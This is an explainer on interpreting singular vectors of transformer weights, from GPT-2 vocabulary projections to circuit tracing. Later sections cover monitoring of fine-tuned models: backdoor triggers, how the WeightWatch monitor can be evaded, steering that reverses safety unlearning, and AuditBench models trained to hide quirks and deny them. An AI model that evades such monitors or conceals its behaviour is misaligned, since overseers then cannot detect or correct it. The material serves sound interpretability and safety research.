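A singular vector is a long list of numbers that don't reveal what it stands for. If the vector lies in the residual stream, the model's output matrix can turn it into words. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black did this with the weights of GPT-2 and found that most of the leading singular vectors gave lists of related words. Their result is a large part of the case for using SVD to find features, so it matters how much a readable list proves.

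### Vocabulary projection

A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual-stream vector $h$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $e_t$ for each token, so token $t$ gets the score $e_t\cdot h$. Vocabulary projection replaces $h$ with a direction $u$ from the weights. One computes $e_t\cdot u$ for every token, sorts the results, and reads the tokens at the top and bottom of the list. The direction raises the scores of the top tokens and lowers those of the bottom tokens. GPT-2 also uses $W_U$ to turn input tokens into vectors, so the results show which tokens' starting vectors point along $u$.

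Researchers had already read activations and MLP output weights this way when Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the method to all of a transformer's weights. Their argument needs a matrix $W_U^+$ that undoes the unembedding, so that $W_U^+W_U$ is the identity. Inserting that identity changes nothing, so for an OV matrix $M$

$$W_U M h = (W_U M W_U^+)(W_U h).$$

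The bracket on the left is a matrix with one row and one column per token. A large entry means that attending to one token raises the score of another. The same method turns each row of the MLP input weights into a list of tokens that the corresponding neuron detects, and each QK matrix into a table of which tokens attend to which.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replace $W_U^+$ with the transpose $W_U^\top$, although the transpose isn't an inverse. A ranking of 50,000 tokens is too long to read, so people look only at the top entries. These represent a vector poorly under the exact inverse, but fairly well under the transpose in GPT-2 medium and similar models. The transpose is also simple to interpret. The entry for input token $a$ and output token $b$ becomes $e_b^\top M e_a$, which is the dot product of $b$'s vector with the head's output when given $a$'s vector.

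Dar and colleagues picked a few of GPT-2 medium's 384 attention heads by hand and listed the 50 strongest token pairs of each. They found heads for gender, geography, spelling, parts of speech and various topics. Because the heads were hand-picked, they show that readable heads exist but give little evidence of how common they are. Among MLP neurons, only about 5% had input and output weights whose top 100 tokens overlapped by at least 15%.

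Better evidence for the method comes from BERT models trained from different random seeds. Dar and colleagues correlated the weights of two such models to match up their layers. When they projected the weights onto the vocabulary first, layers tended to match the layer with the same number in the other model, whereas the matching looked random without the projection. The vocabulary is therefore a meaningful common coordinate system for weights, though Dar and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't mean it captures everything in them.

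The step from here to SVD is short. Substituting $M=\sum_i s_i u_i v_i^\top$ gives

$$e_b^\top M e_a = \sum_i s_i\,(e_b\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot e_a).$$

A full table for one GPT-2 head has about 2.5 billion entries. The SVD replaces it with at most 64 pairs of lists. In each pair, one list contains the tokens that a term detects and the other contains the tokens that it promotes.

### What Millidge and Black found in GPT-2

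Their procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the SVD of a weight matrix.
2. Keep the singular vectors on the side that has the length of the residual stream.
3. Multiply each vector by GPT-2's transposed embedding matrix, which gives one score per token.
4. List the highest-scoring tokens and see whether they have something in common.

In one late attention head of GPT-2 medium (layer 22, head 10), nearly every leading singular vector had to do with written or recorded language. The second was about writing, the third and fourth were about recordings, the fifth and sixth were about journals and newspapers, and the seventh was about social media. Other heads covered organizations or places. Head 3 of the same layer had no common theme, but its vectors gave distinct lists of words about cold, rain, hunting, the undead and animals. Some heads gave mostly punctuation or nothing recognizable.

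Millidge and Black also found readable lists in the MLP weights. The lists from one MLP matrix covered a wider mix of subjects than those from one head, but the readable vectors continued further down the ranking, to somewhere before the hundredth. They had previously applied the same projection to single neurons and judged most of them polysemantic.

As a control, they applied the procedure to random Gaussian matrices and found no related words. This rules out the possibility that GPT-2's token vectors cluster so strongly that any direction would give a readable list. It doesn't test whether the singular vectors are special among the directions that a trained matrix uses. One could test that by randomly rotating a trained matrix's leading singular vectors within the space they span and reading the rotated vectors. If those were equally readable, the readability would come from the space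 rather than the particular axes SVD gives. This matters most where singular values nearly coincide, because the individual vectors are then unstable. When a reader raised this problem, Millidge replied that the OV singular values are fairly well separated, so he didn't think it was the main driver of the result.

### Counting the readable directions

Millidge and Black labelled the first 40 singular vectors of each of GPT-2 medium's 24 MLP input matrices by hand, 960 directions in all. The labelling took about six hours, or some 20 seconds per direction. They counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted one subject, and they rejected doubtful cases and lists with several subjects.

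The share of interpretable directions rose almost steadily with depth. When ordered by rank, the first vector was usually unreadable, the middle ones were the most interpretable, and the later ones were less so.

They then automated the labelling with GPT-3 to cover the first 30 directions of every MLP layer in GPT-2 small, medium and large. They asked GPT-3 what the words in a list had in common, with the option of answering that they had nothing in common. In a second prompt, they asked whether the answer was right, and they counted a direction as interpretable only if it passed both steps. The interpretable share often rose from about 40–50% in early layers to about 80–90% in later ones, but the results were very noisy and the share fell somewhat in the final layers.

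The two methods give similar results across depth but different results across rank. GPT-3's share stayed at roughly 70–80% across all 30 ranks, with no dip for the first vector and no later decline. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency but don't explain it.

The prompt may explain part of the disagreement between GPT-3 and the human labellers. One of its worked examples lists 15 very common tokens, including "the", "and", "of" and a full stop, and gives the answer that most of them are prepositions. Only five are prepositions, and another five are punctuation marks, so the list should fail by the standard used for hand labelling. The first singular vector tends to produce lists that look just like this one, so the example may have taught GPT-3 to accept lists that the human labellers rejected. The second prompt could have caught some of these cases.

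There are other reasons to distrust the exact percentages. GPT-3's answers changed a lot with the number and type of examples in the prompt, and it tended to invent meanings for random-looking lists. Millidge and Black used mostly negative examples to counter this, but they say some of the bias remained. They had no correct labels, only spot checks, and sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own. The rise with depth is the safest finding because both methods show it, but both would also show it if late layers merely wrote in a form closer to the vocabulary.

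### Frequent words, opposite pairs and QK matrices

The first singular vector almost always had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. In layer 22, head 3, the top vector's list contained "GoldMagikarp", a fragment later known as part of a "glitch token", a token that rarely appeared in training.

Something similar happens outside GPT-2's weights. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, found that the vectors language models produce for whole texts also lean towards frequent, uninformative tokens when projected onto the vocabulary. Davis Brown applied SVD to the weights of image networks and reported that the top direction was systematically less interpretable there too. In one network it tended to encode a texture like fur or hair, which is common to many classes of image. The largest term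 often seems to capture what most inputs share, as the first term did in the two-feature example.

A singular vector can be useful to the model even if its word list is unreadable. For example, a vector that makes all common words more likely could help when the model has little idea what comes next and common words are the best guess. It might be a feature even though people would label it uninterpretable because its words share no subject.

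The two ends of a vector can also give separate lists of words. The lists usually concerned the same broad subject, such as hearing at one end and listening at the other. Sometimes they were opposites, most clearly fire and ice in layer 22, head 3. Millidge and Black think this arrangement makes sense for the model because opposite concepts rarely occur together and so interfere little when they lie along the same line. They suggest that the activations may contain the same opposite pairs, but they did not test this.

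SVD can produce opposite pairs even when the model has none. In the earlier example with $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8)$, suppose that the token "fire" has the vector $f_1$ and "ice" has $f_2$. Projecting the two input singular vectors onto these two tokens gives the following scores.

| Singular vector | "fire" | "ice" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.894,\ 0.447)$ | 0.894 | 0.894 | temperature |
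| $(0.447,\ -0.894)$ | 0.447 | −0.447 | fire versus ice |

Both labels are sensible, but the model in the example has separate features for fire and ice that are just 53 degrees apart. The second singular vector has them at opposite ends only because it must be perpendicular to the first, which lies halfway between them. A pair of opposites at the two ends of a singular vector is therefore weak evidence that the model stores them as opposites.

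The method worked much less well on QK matrices. Millidge and Black think this is because attention often depends on syntax or position. For example, an induction head looks for the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whatever that token is, so no list of words would describe what it looks for. Dar and colleagues showed readable token pairs for some QK matrices, but again from selected heads. The two findings are compatible because a matrix can contain a few strong word pairs even if its singular vectors blend many pairs.

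### Removing the "fire" direction

A list of words is a guess about what a direction does, and Millidge and Black also tried an intervention. Because an SVD is a sum, one can delete a single term from a weight matrix by subtracting it:

$$\hat M = M - s_i\,u_i v_i^\top.$$

On a prompt that strongly calls for the word "fire", deleting the fire term from the OV matrix of GPT-2's layer 22, head 3 lowered the log-probability of "fire" substantially more than deleting other terms of the same head did. Deleting a vector labelled "ice" raised the log-probability of "fire".

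This shows that the head was active on the prompt and that the last layers did not cancel the change. It isn't strong evidence that the fire vector is a unit of the model's computation, because most of the result follows from arithmetic. When the head attends to a vector $x$ with weight $a$, the term adds $a\,s_i(v_i\cdot x)(e_{\text{fire}}\cdot u_i)$ to the score of "fire" (ignoring later layers and normalization). Picking $u_i$ for its large projection onto "fire" therefore selects the term with the most influence on that score. At most two of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers come after the edited head's layer, so they have little chance to change the outcome.

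The two-feature example passes the same kind of test. Deleting the "fire versus ice" term changes the matrix's output on a fire input from $(1, 0.6)$ to $(0.8, 0.8)$. The entry for fire falls and the entry for ice rises, even though the deleted direction is not a feature.

Millidge and Black acknowledge that removing one vector from one matrix rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, even when it affected the target word more than other words, because many layers and heads seem to do similar work.

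### From a readable list to a feature

The SVD can also find groups of related words in data that doesn't come from a neural network. Latent semantic analysis, a document-search technique decades older than transformers, does this by applying the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. A reader of Millidge and Black's post pointed out the resemblance and wasn't sure what to conclude. Perhaps the lists reveal little about processing in the model, or perhaps much of that processing really is simple word association.

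The resemblance to latent semantic analysis extends to the details. Latent semantic analysis usually drops or down-weights very frequent words before the SVD, since they would otherwise dominate, and its dimensions are easiest to read after a further rotation, which moves the axes away from the singular vectors. A weight matrix trained on text could easily absorb the same statistics about which words occur together. Related words in a list therefore show that training left topical structure in the matrix, but they don't show which directions the model treats as separate.

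Another problem is that the list captures little of the vector. Millidge and Black built a search tool that turned a set of query words into a vector and looked for singular vectors close to it. Even when the query consisted of a singular vector's own top tokens, the resulting vector had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original. A cosine of 0.5 means that about three quarters of the vector's squared length is missing from the reconstruction. They could not explain the loss, some of which may come from the way the tool averages words.

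The unembedding matrix also has a spectrum of its own, which limits what any vocabulary reading can detect. Write its SVD as $W_U=\sum_j \sigma_j p_j q_j^\top$, so that the scores of a direction $u$ are

$$W_U u = \sum_j \sigma_j\,(q_j\cdot u)\,p_j.$$

Where $\sigma_j$ is small, even a large component of $u$ along $q_j$ barely changes any token's score. Later layers can still use that component, because they apply their own weights to it. Nicola Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) divided this spectrum into bands and filtered them out of the model's internal vectors. The weakest band carries the signals behind attention sinks, which are tokens that many other positions attend to even though their content gives no obvious reason to. The models' prediction loss stayed low when Cancedda suppressed sizeable parts of the spectrum, as long as attention sinks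 were preserved. The list of words for a direction that carries these signals would look like noise, even though the model depends on that direction.

Vocabulary readings are less reliable in early layers for the same reason. They assume that a direction reaches the output more or less unchanged, and early layers fit that assumption poorly. In Manvi and Tajreen's steering test, the vocabulary readings of MLP output directions barely matched the directions' actual effects in the earliest layers, and the correlation was still only 0.35 to 0.69 in layers 18 to 24. A coherent word list from an early layer may therefore describe an effect that the direction doesn't have. It could still describe what the direction detects, especially in a model like GPT-2 or Gemma that uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

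*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), a study of neurons, comes closest to testing the inference directly. It replaces human judgement of readability with kurtosis, which is high when a few tokens get extreme scores and most get ordinary ones. Neurons that earlier work had tied to single concepts had a median kurtosis at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

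ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector and turns it towards nearby directions with high kurtosis. It then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again for further directions. The objective penalizes moving too far from the original vector, because the search would otherwise settle on arbitrary directions with high kurtosis. ROTATE also has to mask glitch tokens, because their extreme vectors can divert the search. Directions with striking word lists are evidently easy to find, even when they are unrelated to the neuron.

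Avrahamy and colleagues then checked the lists against behaviour. A language model described each direction from its top 50 tokens and the texts that activated it most, and then wrote some texts that matched the description and some that did not. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more. The pass rates in four layers of two models were:

| Method | Pass rate |
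|---|---|
| ROTATE | 46–71% |
| SAE features closest to the neuron's weights | 33–49% |
| Random baseline | 17–25% |

Two simpler methods performed at or below chance on Gemma-2. One of them listed the neuron's top tokens, masked them, and listed the next ones. These tests were on neurons, so the pass rates don't carry over to Millidge and Black's singular vectors. But a plausible-looking list failed to predict the neuron's behaviour often enough that singular vectors should get the same check before anyone treats them as features.

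### Work in 2026

Two studies from 2026 extend this approach. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall’Asen et al., 2026) applies SVD to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. Gentile, Dall’Asen and colleagues argue that activation-based methods depend on the choice of dataset, inherit its biases and often explain only whole heads. Their framework uses neither data nor training.

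Image models have no vocabulary of output tokens, so their singular vectors are read in the shared image-text space instead. The supplement to *From Weights to Concepts* describes a procedure that folds layer normalization into the attention weights and projects the singular vectors into that space, where they can be compared with concepts expressed in words. The procedure also removes spurious features. It still depends on a projection to the model's output, so it has the same limits as word lists. For example, a direction that matters only to later layers of the image network may not resemble any caption.

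*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), returns to the GPT-2 family of language models. It treats each term in the SVD of an MLP weight matrix as a "detector-effector unit", in which one singular vector is the detector and its partner is the effector. The SVD of any matrix can be read this way, but the reading is harder to justify in an MLP, because a nonlinearity comes between the two weight matrices and one singular vector in each pair is a pattern over neurons, which can't be translated into words from the vocabulary.

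They add Subspace Contribution Analysis, which estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. This is a better test than judging whether a list looks coherent. They report that the whole framework identifies the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a substitute model, such as SAEs. The speed is expected because there is nothing to train, and it isn't evidence that the directions are features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026), accepted at the same conference, states that the assumption behind such work has lacked a sound justification for attention matrices.

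Measuring contributions isn't enough either. In the two-feature example, the first singular term would rank highest by contribution, although it can't distinguish the features.

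## Singular vectors in circuit tracing and in audits of fine-tuned models

A singular direction can affect a model's behaviour whether or not its word list makes sense. Researchers have tested this by tracing how attention heads pass information to one another and by looking for directions that fine-tuning changed.

### Channels between attention heads

Heads in different layers communicate through the residual stream. An earlier head adds a vector to the stream, and a later head responds to whatever part of it its own matrices read. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score that measures this from the weights alone. If $M$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, and $N$ is the later head's QK or OV matrix, oriented so that it acts on what $M$ writes, the score is

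$$C(N,M)=\frac{\|NM\|_F}{\|N\|_F\,\|M\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this score mostly noisy in GPT-2 small. Heads known to work together didn't reliably score higher than random heads. They therefore took the SVD of $M$ and scored each term $s_i u_i v_i^\top$ separately. The singular value and the input direction then cancel, which leaves

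$$C_i=\frac{\|N u_i\|}{\|N\|_F}.$$

This measures how strongly the later head responds to the direction that the term writes. The whole-head score is noisy because its square is the average of the squared $C_i$, weighted by $s_i^2$, so one well-matched direction barely raises it when there are many others. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, a random direction scores about 0.036. If one of 64 equally strong terms scores 0.3 and the rest score 0.036, the whole head scores only 0.052.

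Their main test case was indirect object identification (IOI), a task whose circuit in GPT-2 small other researchers had already mapped. A typical prompt is "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads pass on a signal that lowers later attention to "John", and mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

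In an inhibition head in layer 8, one term's score with a mover head was about five standard deviations above the average of the other 63 terms. The other inhibition heads also had a dominant term, and a duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two terms. Merullo and colleagues did not find a comparable channel for the third kind of connection they tried, in which an earlier head changes the keys that a later head matches against.

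To test whether the channels matter, they set one singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's weight matrices and ran the edited model. They measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the top-scoring term from a single inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7–14%, though for one of the four heads it had almost no effect. This effect is modest, but the edit removes only one of 64 terms from one head.

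Merullo and colleagues also replaced an inhibition head's output with multiples of its singular vector. Multiples in one direction made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and multiples in the opposite direction made it avoid the second, whatever the names were. The vector therefore encodes position, which explains why projecting it onto the vocabulary would reveal little.

Pushing activations along a direction can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. To check for this, they copied only the channel's activations between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' scores and flipped the model's answer in 35% of cases. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for an earlier baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction trained by gradient descent for this purpose. The singular vectors came from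 the weights without any training for the task, so getting results this close to the trained direction's is good evidence that they lie near the directions the model uses here.

They then used the channel to improve the model's performance on a new task called the Laundry List. Each prompt names $N$ objects and then repeats all but one in shuffled order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, and GPT-2 small tended to answer with the last object.

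One inhibition term could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object, but three terms together could also reach the objects in between. When Merullo and colleagues varied the strengths of the three terms over a grid, each object occupied its own wedge of the three-dimensional space. At around nine or ten objects, the wedges shrank and began to break up. Setting the three strengths to suit the position of the correct answer raised accuracy on three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model scored with four.

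These gains show that the later layers can act on a good signal in this channel. Because the intervention uses the position of the correct answer, they don't show that the model could find the answer more often by itself. The pattern does support the explanation that a crowded channel contributes to the failures on long lists.

### Why a head attends to one token

A composition score describes a pair of heads without reference to any text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, start from a particular prompt instead. When a head attends from position $i$ to position $j$, the SVD of its QK matrix splits the score for the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ into one term per singular value, at most 64 in GPT-2 small. They first fold the head's bias terms into the matrix so that the terms add up exactly to the score. Some terms are large and positive,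 and many are small and of either sign. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. This usually leaves 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three.

The QK matrix doesn't have such a low rank, so the sparsity comes from the inputs. On any one pair of tokens, $x_i$ and $x_j$ have large components along only a few matching pairs of singular vectors. Franco and Crovella suggest how training could produce this. Among rank-one matrices $D$ of a fixed norm, the one that maximizes $x^\top D y$ is proportional to $xy^\top$. A head that must attend to a particular pair of vectors therefore gains most from a term whose singular vectors match the pair. The SVD can align with the vectors that the head must detect one by one if they are perpendicular to each other, but if they are only nearly perpendicular, each is more likely to be a combination of a few singular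 vectors. The proposed mechanism depends on these vectors being close to perpendicular within one head.

The small number of kept terms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection rule produces small sets even from random numbers. Given 64 independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a sum two standard deviations above its expected value, the rule keeps about ten. The recurrence of the same terms across prompts is more convincing. Across 256 IOI prompts, an inhibition head in layer 8 used much the same six or so terms whenever it attended strongly to one token. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term. A duplicate-token head used many, as expected of a head that has to compare whole tokens. However, the prompts came from only 15 templates, so some of this regularity comes from the text.

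Franco and Crovella then searched upstream from three mover heads for the heads that had written into the few directions in use, and repeated the search at every head they reached. After they filtered out rare connections, 52% of the heads in their map also appeared in the earlier account of the IOI circuit, and the map included 69% of the heads in that account.

They tested individual connections by subtracting or doubling the part of an upstream head's output that lay in the chosen directions. Subtracting it nearly always made the model worse at IOI, and doubling it tended to make the model better. These edits barely changed the residual vector, whose cosine similarity to the original was generally above 0.999. As a control, they made the same edits along singular vectors of the same head, chosen at random from those the rule had discarded. The control confirms that the rule picks influential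 terms, but showing that the singular vectors are better than another basis for the same space would require a comparison with randomly rotated axes.

The size of a term's contribution can also mislead. In the two-feature example, with $f_1=(1,0)$ and $f_2=(0.6,0.8)$, suppose a head's QK matrix is $f_1f_1^\top+f_2f_2^\top$, so that tokens attend to other tokens with the same feature. Its SVD has singular values 1.6 and 0.4 and the same two blended directions as before. The scores for a token that carries $f_1$ are as follows.

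| Term | Score on an $f_1$ token | Score on an $f_2$ token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.16 |

The first term supplies 94% of the correct token's score, but it adds the same amount to the wrong token's score, so the second term accounts for the entire difference between them. Attention depends on such differences because the softmax weights each candidate token by its score relative to the others.

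*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) changes the method to deal with this problem. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, defines relative attention as the score on the chosen token minus the average score on the other tokens. With only two tokens, relative attention in the example is 0.16, and the second term accounts for all of it. Relative attention is still linear, so it splits exactly across singular vectors and then across the upstream components that wrote to the stream. The aim is to find the smallest set of components and the smallest subspace such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace.

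This procedure needs one run of the model on one prompt. Most circuit-finding methods instead swap in activations from a second, contrasting prompt, which someone has to write. Franco and Crovella report that the signals they find also help explain attention sinks.

An average over the other tokens only roughly approximates the softmax, in which the strongest competitors count most. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used the actual attention weight instead. Each candidate signal in their method, ACC++, is the output of one upstream component along one singular direction. They estimate how much each candidate affects the attention weight, remove the most influential one, recompute the weight, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. They also found a way to apply one QK matrix per head to models with rotary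 position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on position. Merullo and colleagues had said that their query and key scores did not work for these models.

The new circuits are much smaller. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, the average number of components fell from 688 to 87, and the number of connections from 7,086 to 215. Across the tasks and models studied, most signals used a single singular direction. The reduction in size suggests that many components in the earlier circuits were by-products of the linear approximation.

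ACC++ also allows a check on what signals mean that doesn't rely on a vocabulary. Franco and colleagues collected token pairs on which a signal was strong, had a language model describe what the pairs shared, and had a second model judge whether the description fitted. They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for those pairs than for random ones. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is lenient, since a vague description can beat chance. Even so, more than two thirds of signals failed it in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, although Franco and colleagues had selected every signal for its effect on attention.

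### A learned mask over singular directions

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, extended the decomposition to the MLPs and let an optimizer choose the directions. They began by writing every layer's operations as matrices without separate biases. An affine map $Wx+b$ becomes a single matrix if one appends a constant 1 to the input, because

$$Wx+b=\begin{pmatrix} b & W\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ x\end{pmatrix}.$$

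They did this for each head's QK and OV matrices and for each MLP's input and output weights, then took the SVD of each result. This is convenient, but the value of the appended constant is another arbitrary choice. Appending 10 instead of 1 and dividing $b$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged but changes the singular vectors.

Every singular term then gets a learned number $m_k$ between 0 and 1. The weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the mask to minimize

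$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,p_m\big)+\lambda\sum_k m_k.$$

The first part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$ and is zero if they agree. The second part pushes the mask towards zero. Masking a term in the OV or MLP matrices mixes in activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer, in proportion to $1-m_k$. Masking a term in the QK matrices only weakens it.

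Ahmad and colleagues ran this on GPT-2 small for three tasks: IOI, predicting a number larger than a number given in the text, and choosing the right gendered pronoun.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not applicable | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

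The gender-pronoun result is strong. On IOI the mask lowers accuracy by about nine points, and on the greater-than task the exact-match score is only 0.33, so I wouldn't accept Ahmad and colleagues' description of the loss there as minimal. The kept percentages mean that most directions can carry the values from a similar prompt without changing the answer much, which is a weaker claim than that the rest of the network is unnecessary.

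The learned mask reproduced the model's predictions much better than keeping the directions with the largest singular values did, which fits the evidence from Staats and colleagues that the size of a singular value is a poor guide to the importance of its direction. In one mover head, Ahmad and colleagues found that the first direction gave the first token of the prompt a value 20 to 25 times larger than any later token's. The 7th separated names from action words such as "went" and "gave", and the 28th, which a researcher reading only the top few singular vectors would have missed, responded strongly to names.

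The mask can only weaken or keep the axes that SVD supplies. If a feature lies between two singular vectors, the optimizer has to keep both, and the mask cannot show that they belong together. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and the lack of a formal justification for linking singular directions to separate subroutines.

### The difference between two models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller and more specific dataset. If $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{post}}$ are the same weight matrix before and after, the change is

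$$\Delta W=W_{\text{post}}-W_{\text{base}}.$$

For a layer input $a$, $\Delta W a$ is the difference between the layer's output and what the base weights would have produced. Taking the SVD of $\Delta W$ instead of $W_{\text{post}}$ removes what the model learned before fine-tuning and leaves less to interpret.

The weight change from fine-tuning, $\Delta W$, probably has few important directions, and in many cases the training method guarantees this. For example, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains an added matrix $BA$ with a small inner dimension, so the rank of $\Delta W$ cannot exceed that dimension.

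Ordinary fine-tuning has no such limit, but its updates can still concentrate along a few directions. One training example changes the matrix by the rank-one matrix $-\eta\,g a^\top$, where $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and $a$ is the layer's input activation. The output direction, $-g$, is the change in the layer's output that would reduce the loss. When all the examples teach one behaviour, their activations and desired output changes tend to be similar, so the updates add up along a few directions. Varied examples spread the updates across more directions. The tendency can also weaken because activations shift during training and common optimizers rescale each weight separately, which can raise the rank.

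The two-feature example shows when SVD benefits. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches the layer to add an output $p$ whenever $f_2$ is active and to leave $f_1$ inputs alone. The only matrix that does this is

$$\Delta W=p\,(0,\ 1.25),$$

since $(0,1.25)\cdot f_2=1$ and $(0,1.25)\cdot f_1=0$. It has rank one, so the SVD returns the output direction $p$ exactly. The input direction is $(0,1)$, which is not $f_2$ but does distinguish $f_2$ from $f_1$. Perpendicularity does no harm here because there is only one pair of directions to find.

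If fine-tuning adds two behaviours and $\Delta W$ equals the example matrix $W$, the top singular term again blends them and gives the same output for either feature.

### Monitoring a fine-tuned model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to detect behaviour added or removed by fine-tuning. They mainly targeted backdoors, in which a trigger phrase makes an otherwise safe model comply with harmful requests. Activation-based methods struggle to detect backdoors because the trigger rarely occurs in the text a researcher has collected. In one poisoned model, PCA separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when the data included ten.

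Their method, WeightWatch, works as follows:

1. In every layer, compute $\Delta W$ for the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix, the two that write to the residual stream.
2. Keep the top 20 output singular vectors of each, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary user traffic through the fine-tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
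4. Flag a new input if any token falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as traffic accumulates. If a new input comes from the same distribution as the $n-1$ before it, the chance that it sets a new minimum or maximum along one direction is about $2/n$. For $t$ directions, the rate is at most about $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the bound drops below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs. The bound is loose because one unusual input can set new extremes along many directions at once.

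Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. For eight of them, WeightWatch flagged 93–100% of the completions in which the backdoor was used, with false-alarm rates below 1% on both normal chat and a standard multiple-choice benchmark. For the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the calibration traffic and had already widened the ranges. Detection was much better with a different set of trigger words. Their headline range of 93–100% leaves out the LoRA case, which is the most informative about how to evade the monitor.

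On five models that other researchers had poisoned through reinforcement learning, WeightWatch detected 98.7–100% of triggered prompts. BEAT, an earlier detector that doesn't look at the weights, detected 0.3–32% at a 2% false-alarm rate. A simpler method, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's activations have moved from the base model's, detected 11.5–97.4%. Both this method and WeightWatch need the base model, but only WeightWatch's singular directions gave consistent results, which is useful evidence for the SVD.

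The method also applies to unlearning, in which developers fine-tune a model to remove particular knowledge. Questions about the erased subject should then trigger the monitor. It flagged 91% of completions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter and 95% for one trained to avoid producing harmful content. It flagged only 36% for Zephyr-RMU, a model whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

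Zhong and Raghunathan tested the causal role of the directions by changing activations along selected ones. This recovered 77% of Zephyr-RMU's original score on a hazardous-biology test and 39% on a cybersecurity test. On the model trained against harmful content, steering together with a short added prompt raised the success rate of attacks from 9.6% to 82%. Directions used to monitor fine-tuning can therefore also help an attacker reverse it.

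The method doesn't require individual directions to be features. An alarm on any of more than a thousand directions counts as a detection, so the method works as long as the directions together cover what fine-tuning changed. In the case study, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts was the 12th singular vector of a layer-4 matrix. A researcher who inspected only the first vector of each matrix would have missed it.

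Zhong and Raghunathan also audited three instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing what to look for. They ran a million chat transcripts through each model, collected those with the most extreme values along each direction, and had a language model summarize what they shared. Emoji appeared in the summaries for 26 Qwen directions, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. On prompts where an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. However, political content made up roughly 2–4% of the OLMo fine-tuning data they sampled but appeared in none of the model's directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour much, which is plausible but would need a separate test.

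### Keeping only the largest change

In 2026, another group altered the model itself instead of watching for behaviour at run time. They reduced every weight-difference matrix to its largest singular term, added the result to the base model, and asked the altered model about itself. They tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models built with LoRA. Each model has one of 14 hidden quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to a particular company's researchers, and was further trained not to admit it.

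They hoped that the first singular term would contain the quirk and the weaker terms would contain the training against confession. In the adapter they examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so the first term accounts for at least half of that sum in these matrices.

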